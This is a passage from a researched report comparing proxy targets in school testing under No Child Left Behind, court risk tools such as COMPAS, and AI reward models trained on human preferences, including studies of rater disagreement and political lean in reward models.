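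But firing dishonest teachers may not be enough. *Bad Apples or Bad Orchards?* finds that large cheating scandals tend to arise when school and district leaders push their staff into coordinated cheating.

### Students near the pass mark

A pass rate can also distort teaching when everyone is honest. Imagine a class of 20 with a pass mark of 60. Without extra help, ten students would score 80, four would score 57 and six would score 40. Their teacher has 12 spare hours to tutor students individually, and each hour raises one student's score by a point.

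| Who gets the 12 hours | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Rise in class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four students at 57 | 50% | 70% | 0.6 points |
| The six students at 40 | 50% | 50% | 0.6 points |
| The ten students at 80 | 50% | 50% | 0.6 points |

The class learns the same amount in each case, but the school gets credit only for the first. Now suppose the weakest students learn five times as fast, so two hours each raises their scores from 40 to 50. The class average rises by 3 points instead of 0.6, but the pass rate still doesn't change.

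In *Left Behind by Design* (2010), Neal and Schanzenbach found results in Chicago that fit this incentive. After both the 1996 reforms and the federal law, reading and math scores rose noticeably for students in the middle of the range but not for the weakest. The pattern may not hold everywhere. Ballou and Springer, in a seven-state study cited by Dee and Jacob, found that the federal law helped low-performing students most. Dee and Jacob themselves found fourth-grade math gains near both the bottom and the top of the range.

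Where schools did neglect their weakest students, they failed the law's stated aim of bringing every child up to proficiency. Better tests couldn't have fixed this, because the state already had a score for each child. In the terms used for AI rewards, the target was misweighted, because the formula gave no weight to improvement that didn't carry a student across the pass mark.

A dispute over values doesn't seem to explain this misweighting, though such disputes tend to produce this type of error. An advocate of equality would give extra weight to the student at 40, and a parent whose child scores 80 would want that child to keep learning. Hardly anyone would defend a rule that ignores both students. The people who wrote the law may have liked pass rates because they are easy to explain, or expected the approaching deadline for a 100% pass rate to eventually force schools to help everyone.

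Researchers at C-SAIL, a center that studies education standards, propose using an index with as many performance categories as possible and giving students' growth more weight than their current level. In the example above, an index with narrow categories would reward progress from 40 to 42 as well as from 57 to 60. This would change how much each student's progress in reading and math counts, but it would not address the larger dispute over which subjects count.

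### Less time for everything else

Testing only reading and math gave schools a reason to teach less of everything else, as the multitask model predicts. In a 2007 survey by the Center on Education Policy, a research group in Washington, 62% of school districts said they had increased the time elementary schools spent on reading or math since No Child Left Behind took effect. 44% said they had cut time from other subjects or activities, such as social studies, science, art and recess. The districts reported these changes themselves, and the survey had no comparison group. But Dee and Jacob (2010), in *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools*, also found that the law shifted teaching time toward the two tested subjects.

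Whether this shift is a failure depends on what someone wants from schools, whereas cheating is a failure by everyone's standards. Labaree lists social studies, civics and history among the courses through which schools have tried to form citizens, so someone who puts democratic equality first has lost something important. An employer who needs workers with good arithmetic may think the shift is an improvement. Parents who want to get their children into a good college might welcome or oppose it, depending on what colleges look for.

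Narrowed teaching fits the hypothesis better than the other problems do. The reward counted only some parts of a contested goal, and people who cared about the other parts lost out. But this doesn't show that disagreement made the reward less accurate. Congress may have left civics out because reading and math seemed more urgent, or because they were easier to test. A multiple-choice exam can check whether students know how a bill becomes law, as NAEP's civics test has for decades, but it can't easily check whether they will become responsible voters.

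The loss is also hard to count as a failure under the narrower definitions. Not every group would prefer a longer school day for civics, and nobody has put the lost civics lessons and the extra math on a common scale. There would be stronger evidence of failure if people on all sides agreed that schools had gone too far, as they might if children had hardly any science lessons.

### Do higher scores help students later in life?

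If test scores are a good proxy, teachers who raise them should also help students in adulthood. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II*, linked school records from a large city to tax records for about a million former students. They estimated each teacher's "value-added," or how much higher the teacher's students score than their past scores and backgrounds would predict.

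One year with a teacher who was one standard deviation better on this measure raised a student's chance of attending college at age 20 by 0.82 percentage points, from an average of 37%. It also raised earnings at age 28 by 1.3% and made students less likely to have children as teenagers. Replacing a teacher in the bottom 5% with an average one would raise students' lifetime income by about $250,000 per classroom in present value. If schools had only three years of scores to identify the worst teachers, the gain would be about $185,000.

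Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, reproduced these results in North Carolina but disputed what they mean. Part of the original evidence comes from teachers changing schools or grades, where a rise in scores after a better teacher arrives is taken as that teacher's effect. Rothstein found that when teachers with higher value-added arrived, their new students had often done better the year before too, and a new fourth-grade teacher can't have caused last year's third-grade scores. Once he adjusted for such differences between students, the estimated long-run effects were 33 to 80% smaller, depending on the outcome, and the estimates based on teacher moves were no longer statistically different from zero.

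In *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017) replied that even valid research designs would fail this check. They also argued that Rothstein's way of filling in missing data creates bias, and that his adjustments give unreliable estimates of long-term effects. The two sides haven't agreed. The evidence suggests that score gains can reflect something of lasting value to students, but the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

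Even the larger estimates wouldn't prove that scores make a good target. Chetty and colleagues say that value-added could be useful for judging teachers if it stays about as informative once schools use it that way. Goodhart's law and the Texas scores both give reason to doubt that it would. The outcomes Chetty and colleagues studied also fit some of Labaree's aims better than others. Higher earnings matter for both social efficiency and social mobility, but the study compares some students with others, so it can't easily show whether better-taught students produced more or only took good jobs that would otherwise have gone to other students. It also doesn't measure citizenship.

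In *What Do Test Scores Miss?* (2018), another economist, C. Kirabo Jackson, measured how ninth-grade teachers in North Carolina affected students' test scores and their behavior, which he tracked through absences, suspensions, course grades and whether students repeated the year. The two effects were only weakly correlated, so the teachers who raised scores were often not the ones who improved behavior. Teachers' effects on behavior predicted whether students finished high school better than their effects on scores did. Using both measures, Jackson could predict more than twice as much of the variation in teachers' long-run effects as he could with scores alone.

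Jackson's results support the view that tests are an incomplete measure. Almost everyone wants students to finish high school, whether they care about citizens, workers or their own children, so people who disagree about the purpose of schools can still agree that ignoring teachers' effects on behavior is a failure. Schools could measure behavior using the absences, suspensions and grades they already record. But these records might quickly become misleading if jobs depended on them, because teachers assign the grades and principals decide whom to suspend.

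### How the target changed

As the 2013–14 deadline approached, it became clear that most schools would miss the target of 100% proficiency. The Obama administration began giving states waivers that let them set different goals if they adopted other reforms. The government had been penalizing ineffective schools for more than a decade when *Grading the No Child Left Behind Waivers*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, urged policymakers to clearly define effective schools.

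In December 2015, Congress replaced the law with the Every Student Succeeds Act. It dropped both the deadline and the federal definition of adequate yearly progress, and let states set their own goals and choose most of their own penalties. States now had to judge schools on several measures:

- proficiency in reading and math;
- graduation rates, for high schools;
- students' growth or another academic measure, for elementary and middle schools;
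- the progress of students who are learning English;
- at least one other measure of school quality or student success.

For the last of these, most states chose a measure based on chronic absence, one of the behaviors that Jackson found tests had missed. States therefore have some room to act on different ideas of a good school. But the academic measures together must count for much more than the measures of school quality, so states can't replace test scores with a measure of citizenship.

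States were still working under this law in 2025 and 2026, and some were changing their own tests and rules. Massachusetts voters decided in 2024 that students no longer have to pass the state test to graduate, though they still have to take it. Texas has replaced its test twice since Klein and colleagues studied it. Under a 2025 law, the state will replace it again in 2027–28, with three shorter tests a year instead of one long one.

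The revisions removed the requirement that every student be proficient, which no state could meet, and relaxed the penalties. But states must still test reading and math in the same grades as in 2002, publish the results by race and income, and count how many students reach the pass mark.

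## What happened when courts used tools that predict rearrest?

Under No Child Left Behind, teachers and principals were trying to raise the test results that stood in for good schooling. Court risk tools are under much less of this pressure because statisticians fit them to outcomes that have already happened. If a court tool's predictions don't match its goal, the choice of proxy is therefore more likely to be the cause.

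### From justice to rearrest

To build a tool, statisticians collect the records of people who went through the courts years ago. For each person, they note facts such as age and number of earlier arrests, and whether the police arrested the person again within a fixed period, often two years. This yes-or-no outcome is the label. A statistical method then finds the weights on age, earlier arrests and the other facts that best predict the label. The tool applies these weights to each new defendant and gives the judge a score or a risk category. The judge may consult it when deciding whether to release the person before trial, or how long a sentence to give after conviction.

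People want justice from judges, but court records contain no measure of it. Turning justice into a training label takes several steps, and each step loses part of what people wanted.

| Step | What gets lost | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| From justice to public safety | Liberty before trial, equal treatment, how blameworthy someone is | Dispute over values |
| From public safety to offending | How serious each crime is | Dispute over values |
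| From offending to rearrest | Crimes that police never solve | Measurement gap |
| From all defendants to released ones | What jailed people would have done | Measurement gap |

Even a perfect count of crimes wouldn't settle the disputes over values. Someone has to decide how high a risk justifies jail, and that depends on how bad it is to release a person who goes on to offend, compared with jailing one who wouldn't have. If the first mistake is C times as bad as the second, jailing someone whose probability of offending is p does less expected harm than releasing them when

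p · C > 1 − p, or p > 1/(1 + C).

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates of C from 2.6 to more than 15, which put the cutoff anywhere from 28% down to about 6%. Someone who thinks it better to let ten guilty people go free than to punish one innocent person would set C at 0.1 and the cutoff at 91%. People who choose such different cutoffs could still accept the same forecasts.

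The label also treats very different offenses alike. The news organization ProPublica pointed out in *Machine Bias* (2016) that one widely used score counted misdemeanors such as driving with an expired license. An arrest for that counts as much as one for robbery. A tool can predict violent crime separately, but someone still has to choose which offenses matter.

The gap between offending and rearrest is different, because people on every side could recognize it as an error. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose that 400 of every 1,000 people in each of two neighborhoods commit a crime, but police catch half of the offenders in one neighborhood and a quarter in the other. Police will record 200 new arrests per 1,000 people in the first neighborhood and 100 in the second, so a tool fitted to those records will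 rate people from the first as twice as risky.

This matters for race because Black and white Americans are arrested at different rates even for some crimes that they commit about equally often, as Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) note in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*. Coston and colleagues treat this as a problem of construct validity, separate from the question of whether a tool serves people's values. They also argue that it is hard to judge whether a tool serves those values until it predicts what its designers think it predicts.

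### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known argument about such a tool began in 2016, when ProPublica investigated Northpointe's COMPAS software. Defendants in Broward County, Florida, answered a questionnaire when they entered jail, and the software gave each one scores from 1 to 10. One woman with four juvenile misdemeanors got an 8 after she and a friend took a child's bike and scooter. A man arrested for petty theft, who had already committed two armed robberies, got a 3. He later committed grand theft, while she committed no further offenses.

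To test whether the two cases were part of a pattern, reporters obtained the county's scores from 2013 and 2014 and matched them to later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the results for 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants, counting any score above 4 as "higher risk."

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Had a new arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
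| Rated higher risk, among people with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among people with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| Had a new arrest, among people rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica called the tool biased because of the second and third rows. Black defendants who were not rearrested were almost twice as likely as white ones to get a higher-risk rating. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk rating meant nearly the same thing for both groups, as the last row shows. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also defended the tool in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They found that it was calibrated, meaning that people with the same score were equally likely to be rearrested whatever their race.

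In an analysis for The Washington Post (2016), a group of researchers saw an ethical question underlying the technical argument. A judge wants to know how likely a person with a high score is to offend, while a defendant who will not offend wants to know how likely the tool is to give them a high score anyway. ProPublica's response to Northpointe quoted a similar view, that the tool might be unbiased from the judge's perspective but biased from the defendant's.

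### Why both sides couldn't get what they wanted

Chouldechova showed that the two kinds of fairness conflict whenever the groups have different rates of rearrest and the tool makes mistakes. Four quantities matter:

- The base rate, p, is the share of a group with a new arrest.
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people rated high risk who have a new arrest.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool rated low risk.
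- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without a new arrest whom the tool rated high risk.

Out of everyone in the group, the tool correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR). For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of people with no new arrest, 1 − p, gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a tool is used on two groups of 1,000 people, with rearrest rates of 50% and 30%. In both groups, 60% of the people it flags are rearrested (a PPV of 0.6), and it fails to flag 40% of those who are rearrested (an FNR of 0.4).

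| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People with a new arrest | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 180 |
| People with no new arrest | 500 | 700 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 40% | about 17% |

In both groups, 60% of flags are correct and the tool misses 40% of rearrests. Yet people who are not rearrested are more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged if they are in the first group. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, found a similar conflict between calibration and equal average scores across groups for people with the same outcome.

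The county could have equalized the false positive rates. Chouldechova calculated that if flags had also stayed equally reliable, the tool would have missed about 70% of the Black defendants who had a new arrest, instead of 28%. The county could also have used different cutoffs for Black and white defendants, but then a high-risk rating would no longer have meant the same thing for both groups.

Better data could narrow the gap. If police are quicker to arrest Black people who offend, the true base rates are closer together than 51% and 39%. Perfect forecasts would have no false positives. But as long as base rates differ and forecasts are imperfect, a better measure can't settle this dispute, because the two sides can agree about every number in the table and still disagree about which ones should be equal.

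This is a clear case of a contested goal, but it is weaker evidence that disagreement over a goal makes rewards worse. The same arithmetic applies to a blood test for a disease that is more common in one group than another, even though everyone wants the same thing from the test. The burden on Black defendants who would have stayed out of trouble is stronger evidence, because they had no say in choosing the tool.

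COMPAS was also only moderately accurate, which nobody should have wanted. Given one person who had a new arrest and one who didn't, it would rate the first as riskier about 64% to 70% of the time, depending on the estimate, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Northpointe's own study cited 70% as the usual mark of satisfactory accuracy. This failure has more to do with how hard it is to predict people's behavior than with any dispute about justice.

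### Could an algorithm improve on judges?

A mediocre tool might still beat an unaided judge. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, tested this with bail decisions in New York City. The comparison was difficult because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

They got around this partly by comparing judges who differ in strictness but see similar defendants, since cases are assigned largely by chance. For example, a lenient judge might release 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 18 miss court or commit a crime. A stricter judge might release 80, of whom 14 do. The algorithm starts with the 90 people the lenient judge released and selects the 10 it considers riskiest to jail. If 6 of those 10 were among the 18, then 12 of the remaining 80 miss court or commit a crime, compared with 14 of the stricter judge's 80. This comparison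 uses only observed outcomes.

In simulations, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The study mainly counted failure to appear in court as "crime", because New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues warned that judges may have goals beyond the outcome the algorithm predicts, such as preventing violent crime in particular or reducing racial inequity. They checked these goals too, and found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime and racial disparities at the same time. This is good evidence that training on an imperfect label can still produce gains that people with different priorities would welcome. But researchers can check only the goals they think of. If a judge releases a risky 19-year-old because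 jail might ruin his life, this method counts the decision as a bad forecast.

### What judges did with the scores

The simulations assume that somebody follows the algorithm. In practice, judges could usually ignore it, and many did.

A 2011 law required Kentucky's judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail. The law professor Megan Stevenson studied the results, and The Intercept (2020) reported her findings. In the following months, the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, and it rose more among people the tool rated low or moderate risk. By the start of 2016, more than half of that overall increase had disappeared as judges returned to their earlier habits. *Judging Risk* reports a federal judge's finding that local judges in Harris County, Texas, had departed from official release recommendations as much as 66% of the time.

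These departures don't necessarily mean that judges had different values. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* attributes the departures to the politics of how judges get and keep their jobs. An elected judge who releases someone who then commits a murder may lose the next election, while one who jails a harmless person probably won't. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) identifies another pressure, because using scores that misrepresent risk can undermine a judge's legitimacy. Judges might still welcome a score, as Theodore Porter's account of officials using numbers to protect themselves would suggest, but it protects them only if people trust it.

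Virginia provides better evidence of a conflict over goals. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that after the state introduced risk assessments into felony sentencing, judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter sentences to people with low ones. But judges were systematically lenient toward young defendants, whom the tool tends to rate as high risk. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence, because many people think the young are less to blame for what they do. The published version (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) describes the judges' departures from the tool as "suggestive of alternative objectives" and reports no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

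A judge and the tool's designer could agree on a 19-year-old's chance of rearrest and still want different sentences. The label left out blame, which matters to many people, and better police records would not have added it. This is some of the best court evidence for the misspecification claim. It also complicates the comparison with judges in New York, because some decisions that look like forecasting errors may have been deliberate acts of mercy.

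Researchers can test the effect of a score more directly by choosing at random which judges or cases get one. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment in which judges read about hypothetical defendants. Adding risk information lowered the probability of incarceration from 59.5% to 44.4% for affluent defendants, but raised it from 45.8% to 61.2% for relatively poor ones. So a score can have opposite effects on different groups, depending on how judges interpret it. Judges may behave differently with real defendants, however.

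Kosuke Imai and colleagues studied real cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. The county used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which adds up points for a defendant's age and criminal history. The judge saw the PSA report in a randomly chosen subset of cases. An early analysis found that providing the report had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. The most recent analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues including Imai, examined how often the judge imposed cash bail on people who would have missed court or been arrested again without it, and how often the judge did not impose it on people who wouldn't have.

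Seeing the PSA's recommendations didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate, and replacing the judge with the PSA or a large language model would have made them worse. This shows that a tool's advantage over judges depends on the tool and the place, though it doesn't refute the New York simulations, which used a more flexible algorithm on many more cases. It also counts against blaming every disappointing result on judges' stubbornness, since following this tool more closely wouldn't have helped.

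### The case against predictive optimization

Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan think the trouble goes beyond individual tools. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), they criticize the practice of using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making decisions about that person based on the prediction. They examined eight systems from several fields, including criminal justice, and raised seven objections that they consider hard to fix by technical means:

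1. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
2. The label often differs from what people care about.
3. The people in the training data differ from those the tool will score.
4. Social outcomes are hard to predict accurately.
5. Tools can perform differently for different groups.
6. People have little chance to contest a decision.
7. People may change their behavior to get a better score.

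A tool might correctly predict that a defendant will miss court without showing why. If he has no car, a bus ticket would solve the problem better than jail. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that researchers should judge these systems by how they change decisions and people's lives, since an accurate prediction may improve neither.

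Most of the seven objections would apply even if everyone agreed about justice. Only the second and sixth have much to do with contested goals, and the second covers simple measurement gaps as well as disputes over values. Wang and colleagues therefore give a strong reason to distrust tools like COMPAS, but only a modest reason to think that disagreement about goals makes them fail.

One reply is that judges also apply goals that nobody has agreed on, usually without stating them. Liu, Raji and colleagues say that a pretrial tool should be compared with what would happen without it, which is judges using their own discretion. That discretion also has problems. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang report in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* that Black defendants in their data were 3.6 percentage points more likely than white defendants to get monetary bail. A tool's weights are at least written down, although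 a company may keep them secret.

The reply is persuasive against anyone who thinks that removing a tool also removes the value judgments, but judges' flaws don't make a flawed tool legitimate. Judges can also explain their decisions, and they differ from one another, so a county with 20 judges applies something like 20 sets of weights. If they all followed the same tool, similar defendants would be treated more consistently, but any mistake in the tool's weights would affect every courtroom.

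Experts' decisions might also help improve the label. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) studied a hotline for reports of child abuse, where existing tools predicted whether a child would end up in foster care. Staff consistently treated some cases as high risk even though the label didn't capture the danger, perhaps because the family needed help but the child didn't need to be removed. The researchers trained a model to follow the experts where they seemed to agree and the recorded outcomes elsewhere, which made it more precise on such cases. The method works best for the less contested parts of a decision, and the researchers warn that experts can agree because they share a bias.

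### Testing whether a tool predicts the wrong thing

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes a more recent test for one kind of misspecification, which doesn't require a perfect measure of the goal. The test compares how well a score predicts an acceptable outcome, such as rearrest, with how well it predicts something it shouldn't track, such as whether a defendant is under 25. It first converts the score into the best available probability of each outcome, then measures the error in each person's two probabilities. The tool passes if the errors are reliably larger for the unwanted outcome.

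COMPAS didn't pass for age and narrowly missed for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. Coston treats both results as inconclusive, because a tool can miss the threshold when the sample is too small to show a difference. The data didn't rule out the possibility that COMPAS mainly detects whether defendants are young or Black, though they don't prove it. Even a pass wouldn't have shown that COMPAS predicts crime well, since a tool can predict rearrest well even if rearrest is a poor measure of crime.

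People may also disagree about which outcome to treat as unwanted. A person who cares only about public safety might not mind if a score mostly flags young people, because they offend more often. The Virginia judges who treated youth as a reason for mercy probably would object. The method can show whether a score tracks age more closely than rearrest, but not how much that should matter.

### How courts revised or dropped the tools

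Kentucky replaced its original tool with the PSA in 2013. The PSA's designers named two of its scores "new criminal activity" and "new violent criminal activity," but the organization that now promotes it says "arrest" instead of "activity." The new wording makes it easier to see that the scores predict arrests rather than crimes, but it doesn't change what they predict.

The US Justice Department uses a similar tool, PATTERN, to help decide which federal prisoners can earn early release. In January 2020 the department removed age at first arrest from the formula. It adopted a corrected version with new cutoffs in 2022.

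New Jersey nearly eliminated cash bail in 2017 and gave its judges a risk tool, the PSA. Its jail population fell sharply, but Liu, Raji and colleagues caution that the effect of such tools is hard to separate from that of the wider reforms that accompany them. In February 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, an advocacy group that had promoted risk tools, withdrew its support for them. That November, California's voters rejected Proposition 25, which would have replaced cash bail with a system based on risk assessments. Bail companies opposed the measure because it threatened their business. Some civil rights groups wanted to end cash bail but opposed the measure because they thought the tools would be biased. When Illinois abolished cash bail in 2023, it let judges consult risk tools but didn't allow them to jail someone on the basis of a score alone.

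These decisions changed the formulas, the cutoffs and the power of the scores more than they changed the label. In her 2026 test of COMPAS, Coston still used rearrest within two years as a proxy for reoffending. She called the proxy imperfect and said she wasn't recommending that anyone build a tool with it.

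## How do reward models handle questions on which people disagree?

Developers fit reward models to people's opinions of answers, whereas statisticians fit court tools to arrests, which the police either recorded or didn't. Any disagreement between people is therefore already in a reward model's training data. How much of it the model reflects depends on what developers do with those opinions.

### From choices to a score

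A reward model learns from people's choices between two answers, y₁ and y₂, to a prompt x. It is usually a language model adapted to produce a number, r(x, y), as each answer's score. Most developers convert these scores into probabilities with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, writes as

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))).

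If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance.

Training adjusts the scores to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave the chosen answer. The penalty is about 0.13 if that probability was 88%, and about 2.1 if it was only 12%. Over thousands of pairs, the model learns which features people tend to choose in an answer.

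Suppose four people compare two answers and three prefer the first. If the developer keeps all four votes, the total penalty is lowest when the model gives the first answer a 75% chance of being preferred, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 between the answers' scores. But developers often keep only the majority's choice, so a 3–1 split is recorded as a single win, just as a 4–0 split would be. The penalty then keeps falling as the probability approaches 100%, and only the influence of other pairs and the end of training stop the gap from growing.

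*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied disagreement in HateXplain, a dataset of labeled social media posts. It found that models trained on majority labels were overconfident about posts on the boundary between hateful and merely offensive. It suggests, as a hypothesis to test, that reward models have the same problem. Each post had only three labels, so the study couldn't separate real disagreement from mistakes.

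### What people disagreed about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the individual votes behind two datasets that developers use to train reward models. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and said whether the one they preferred was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the differences between ratings. Most of the prompts came from real conversations with chatbots.

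They counted a pair as divided if people disagreed about which answer was better, unless everyone's preference was slight. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided. They then read samples of divided pairs and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 38% | 44% |
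| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| How technical the answer was | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Whether safety required a refusal | 16% | 0% |
| Which of two refusals was better | 20% | 0% |

Most of these causes have little to do with conflicting values. When someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer had 356 words and the other 53. People who prefer the short answer may be in a hurry, but they don't have a different idea of what gifts are for. A chatbot could satisfy both groups by asking how much detail they want. A request to "pretend you are a postgresql server" divided people because it was unclear whether the model should describe the database software or imitate it.

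The safety cases come closest to a contested goal. In one, a user asked about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer listed some, and the other said there were none. People could agree about how each method affects the pet and still disagree about which answer was right. But these cases made up a minority of the divided pairs in one dataset and none of the sample from the other. The percentages are also rough, because the samples were small and the researchers agreed only moderately when they labeled the same pairs independently (kappa just under 0.6).

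### How strongly reward models took sides

Zhang and colleagues then trained Bradley–Terry reward models on each dataset and tested them on new pairs. They measured how strongly a model favored the answer it scored higher, on a scale from 0.5 (no preference) to 1 (certainty).

| Training data and type of test pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority choice only: people agreed | 0.786 | 0.751 |
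| Majority choice only: people were divided | 0.798 | 0.722 |
| Majority choice only: strong preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.731 |
| Every vote: people agreed | 0.669 | 0.718 |
| Every vote: people were divided | 0.663 | 0.678 |
| Every vote: strong preferences on both sides | 0.690 | 0.694 |

A well-calibrated model would give an answer a probability close to 1 when everyone prefers it, 0.75 when people split 3–1 in its favor, and 0.5 when they split evenly. The models trained on majority choices favored one answer about as strongly on divided pairs as on agreed ones. They favored it slightly less strongly on divided pairs in HelpSteer2 and slightly more strongly in MultiPref, though the MultiPref difference could be chance, with 127 agreed and 178 divided test pairs.

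Training on every vote made the models less confident on both kinds of pair, but it hardly helped them tell the two apart. The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't force this result, since it can represent an even split as a score gap of zero. The models seem not to have learned which features of an answer divide people. Even if they had, a gap of zero could mean either indifference or strong feelings on both sides.

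Many developers also use ordinary language models as judges, prompting them to compare two answers. On MultiPref, Zhang and colleagues found that such a judge picked a winner for 73.8% of the pairs that people disagreed about and 73.1% of those they agreed about. They also studied WildBench, a test that ranks chatbots using a model's judgments. Of the 50 prompts they predicted would be most divisive, 21 involved a disagreement over whether to comply or refuse, and in all 21 the judge preferred the answer that complied. WildBench would therefore give a lower score to a model trained to refuse whenever a substantial group of users would want it to, even if that policy was deliberate and defensible.

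These experiments show that reward models lose information about disagreement, but they don't show that contested values cause worse rewards. Reward models would lose information about a dispute over bullet points in the same way as a dispute over animal cruelty, and the experiments didn't compare the two.

### Do reward models lean left?

Political statements test more directly how reward models handle conflicting values. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. Three publicly available reward models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

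To test whether reward models lean left only because the people who supplied the preferences did, Fulay and colleagues trained new models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four sets of facts, including science questions and claims checked against Wikipedia, and three sizes of a language model called Pythia. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model still preferred left-leaning statements.

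They considered two explanations for the political lean. One was political material in the training data. It made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, but the lean remained after they removed what they found. The other was that false statements and right-leaning ones might share some feature of style, such as more negative words. A very simple model that was given only short runs of words showed a similar lean on one dataset, but not consistently on the other three.

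Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that models lean left because developers train them to be harmless and honest. He thinks that avoiding harm, treating people fairly and accepting scientific evidence are closer to left-wing principles. Developers don't usually train models to honor authority, loyalty or the sacred, which matter more to many conservatives. On this view, a model that didn't lean left would be less honest or more harmful.

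The results on individual topics don't fit this argument well. If respect for scientific evidence explained the lean, the lean would be especially large on climate change. But in the models trained on facts, it was over three times as large on labor unions as on climate change, even though people's disagreements about unions are much more about values. The same models preferred right-leaning statements on taxes and the death penalty. Hagendorff's argument about harm also assumes an answer to a contested question, since people on both sides of the abortion debate say they are preventing harm.

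A third possibility is that reward models inherit values from the language models that developers build them on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked reward models to score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of these models on the same preferences. The one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

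Among ten leading reward models, those built on Llama generally favored words about individual achievement, and those built on Gemma generally favored words about relationships. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. The difference narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. With about 100,000 comparisons, they could largely remove the difference between Llama and Gemma, but not between either of them and a third model, Qwen.

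This is evidence of a failure that people with different values could all recognize, because if the same votes produce a different reward depending on which model a developer starts from, the reward partly depends on something other than the votes. But the experiment concerned love and freedom, not political leaning, so it doesn't explain Fulay and colleagues' result. They built all 12 of their fact-trained models on Pythia, so they couldn't separate the effect of the facts from that of the starting model. They also cite earlier work in which language models leaned somewhat right before fine-tuning and left afterward, which counts against the idea that the reward models simply inherited their political leaning from the starting model.

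### Whose values fit best?

Later studies complicate the idea of a general left-wing lean. Elle compared seven reward models with American survey answers from 60 demographic groups. The models best matched people from the South and people with less formal education, who are not the groups one would most expect a left-leaning model to match. How close the match was depended more on the reward model than on the group, but the models ranked the groups in a fairly similar order.

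The studies' methods may explain part of the difference. Fulay and colleagues checked which of two statements scored higher, whereas Elle converted each model's scores into a percentage for each possible answer and compared those percentages with a group's answers. A model with weak preferences would produce fairly even percentages, and so would a group whose members disagree. The two could match closely without sharing any opinions.

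In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the World Values Survey, which covers more than 100 countries, to test two trained reward models and four language models acting as judges on pairs of answers that expressed opposing values. All six tended to prefer secular answers, such as ones that gave less importance to God and national pride, and moderately favored self-expression over economic and physical security. Only 29% of the survey's respondents fell into the secular, self-expressive group, while 41% fell into the opposite group.

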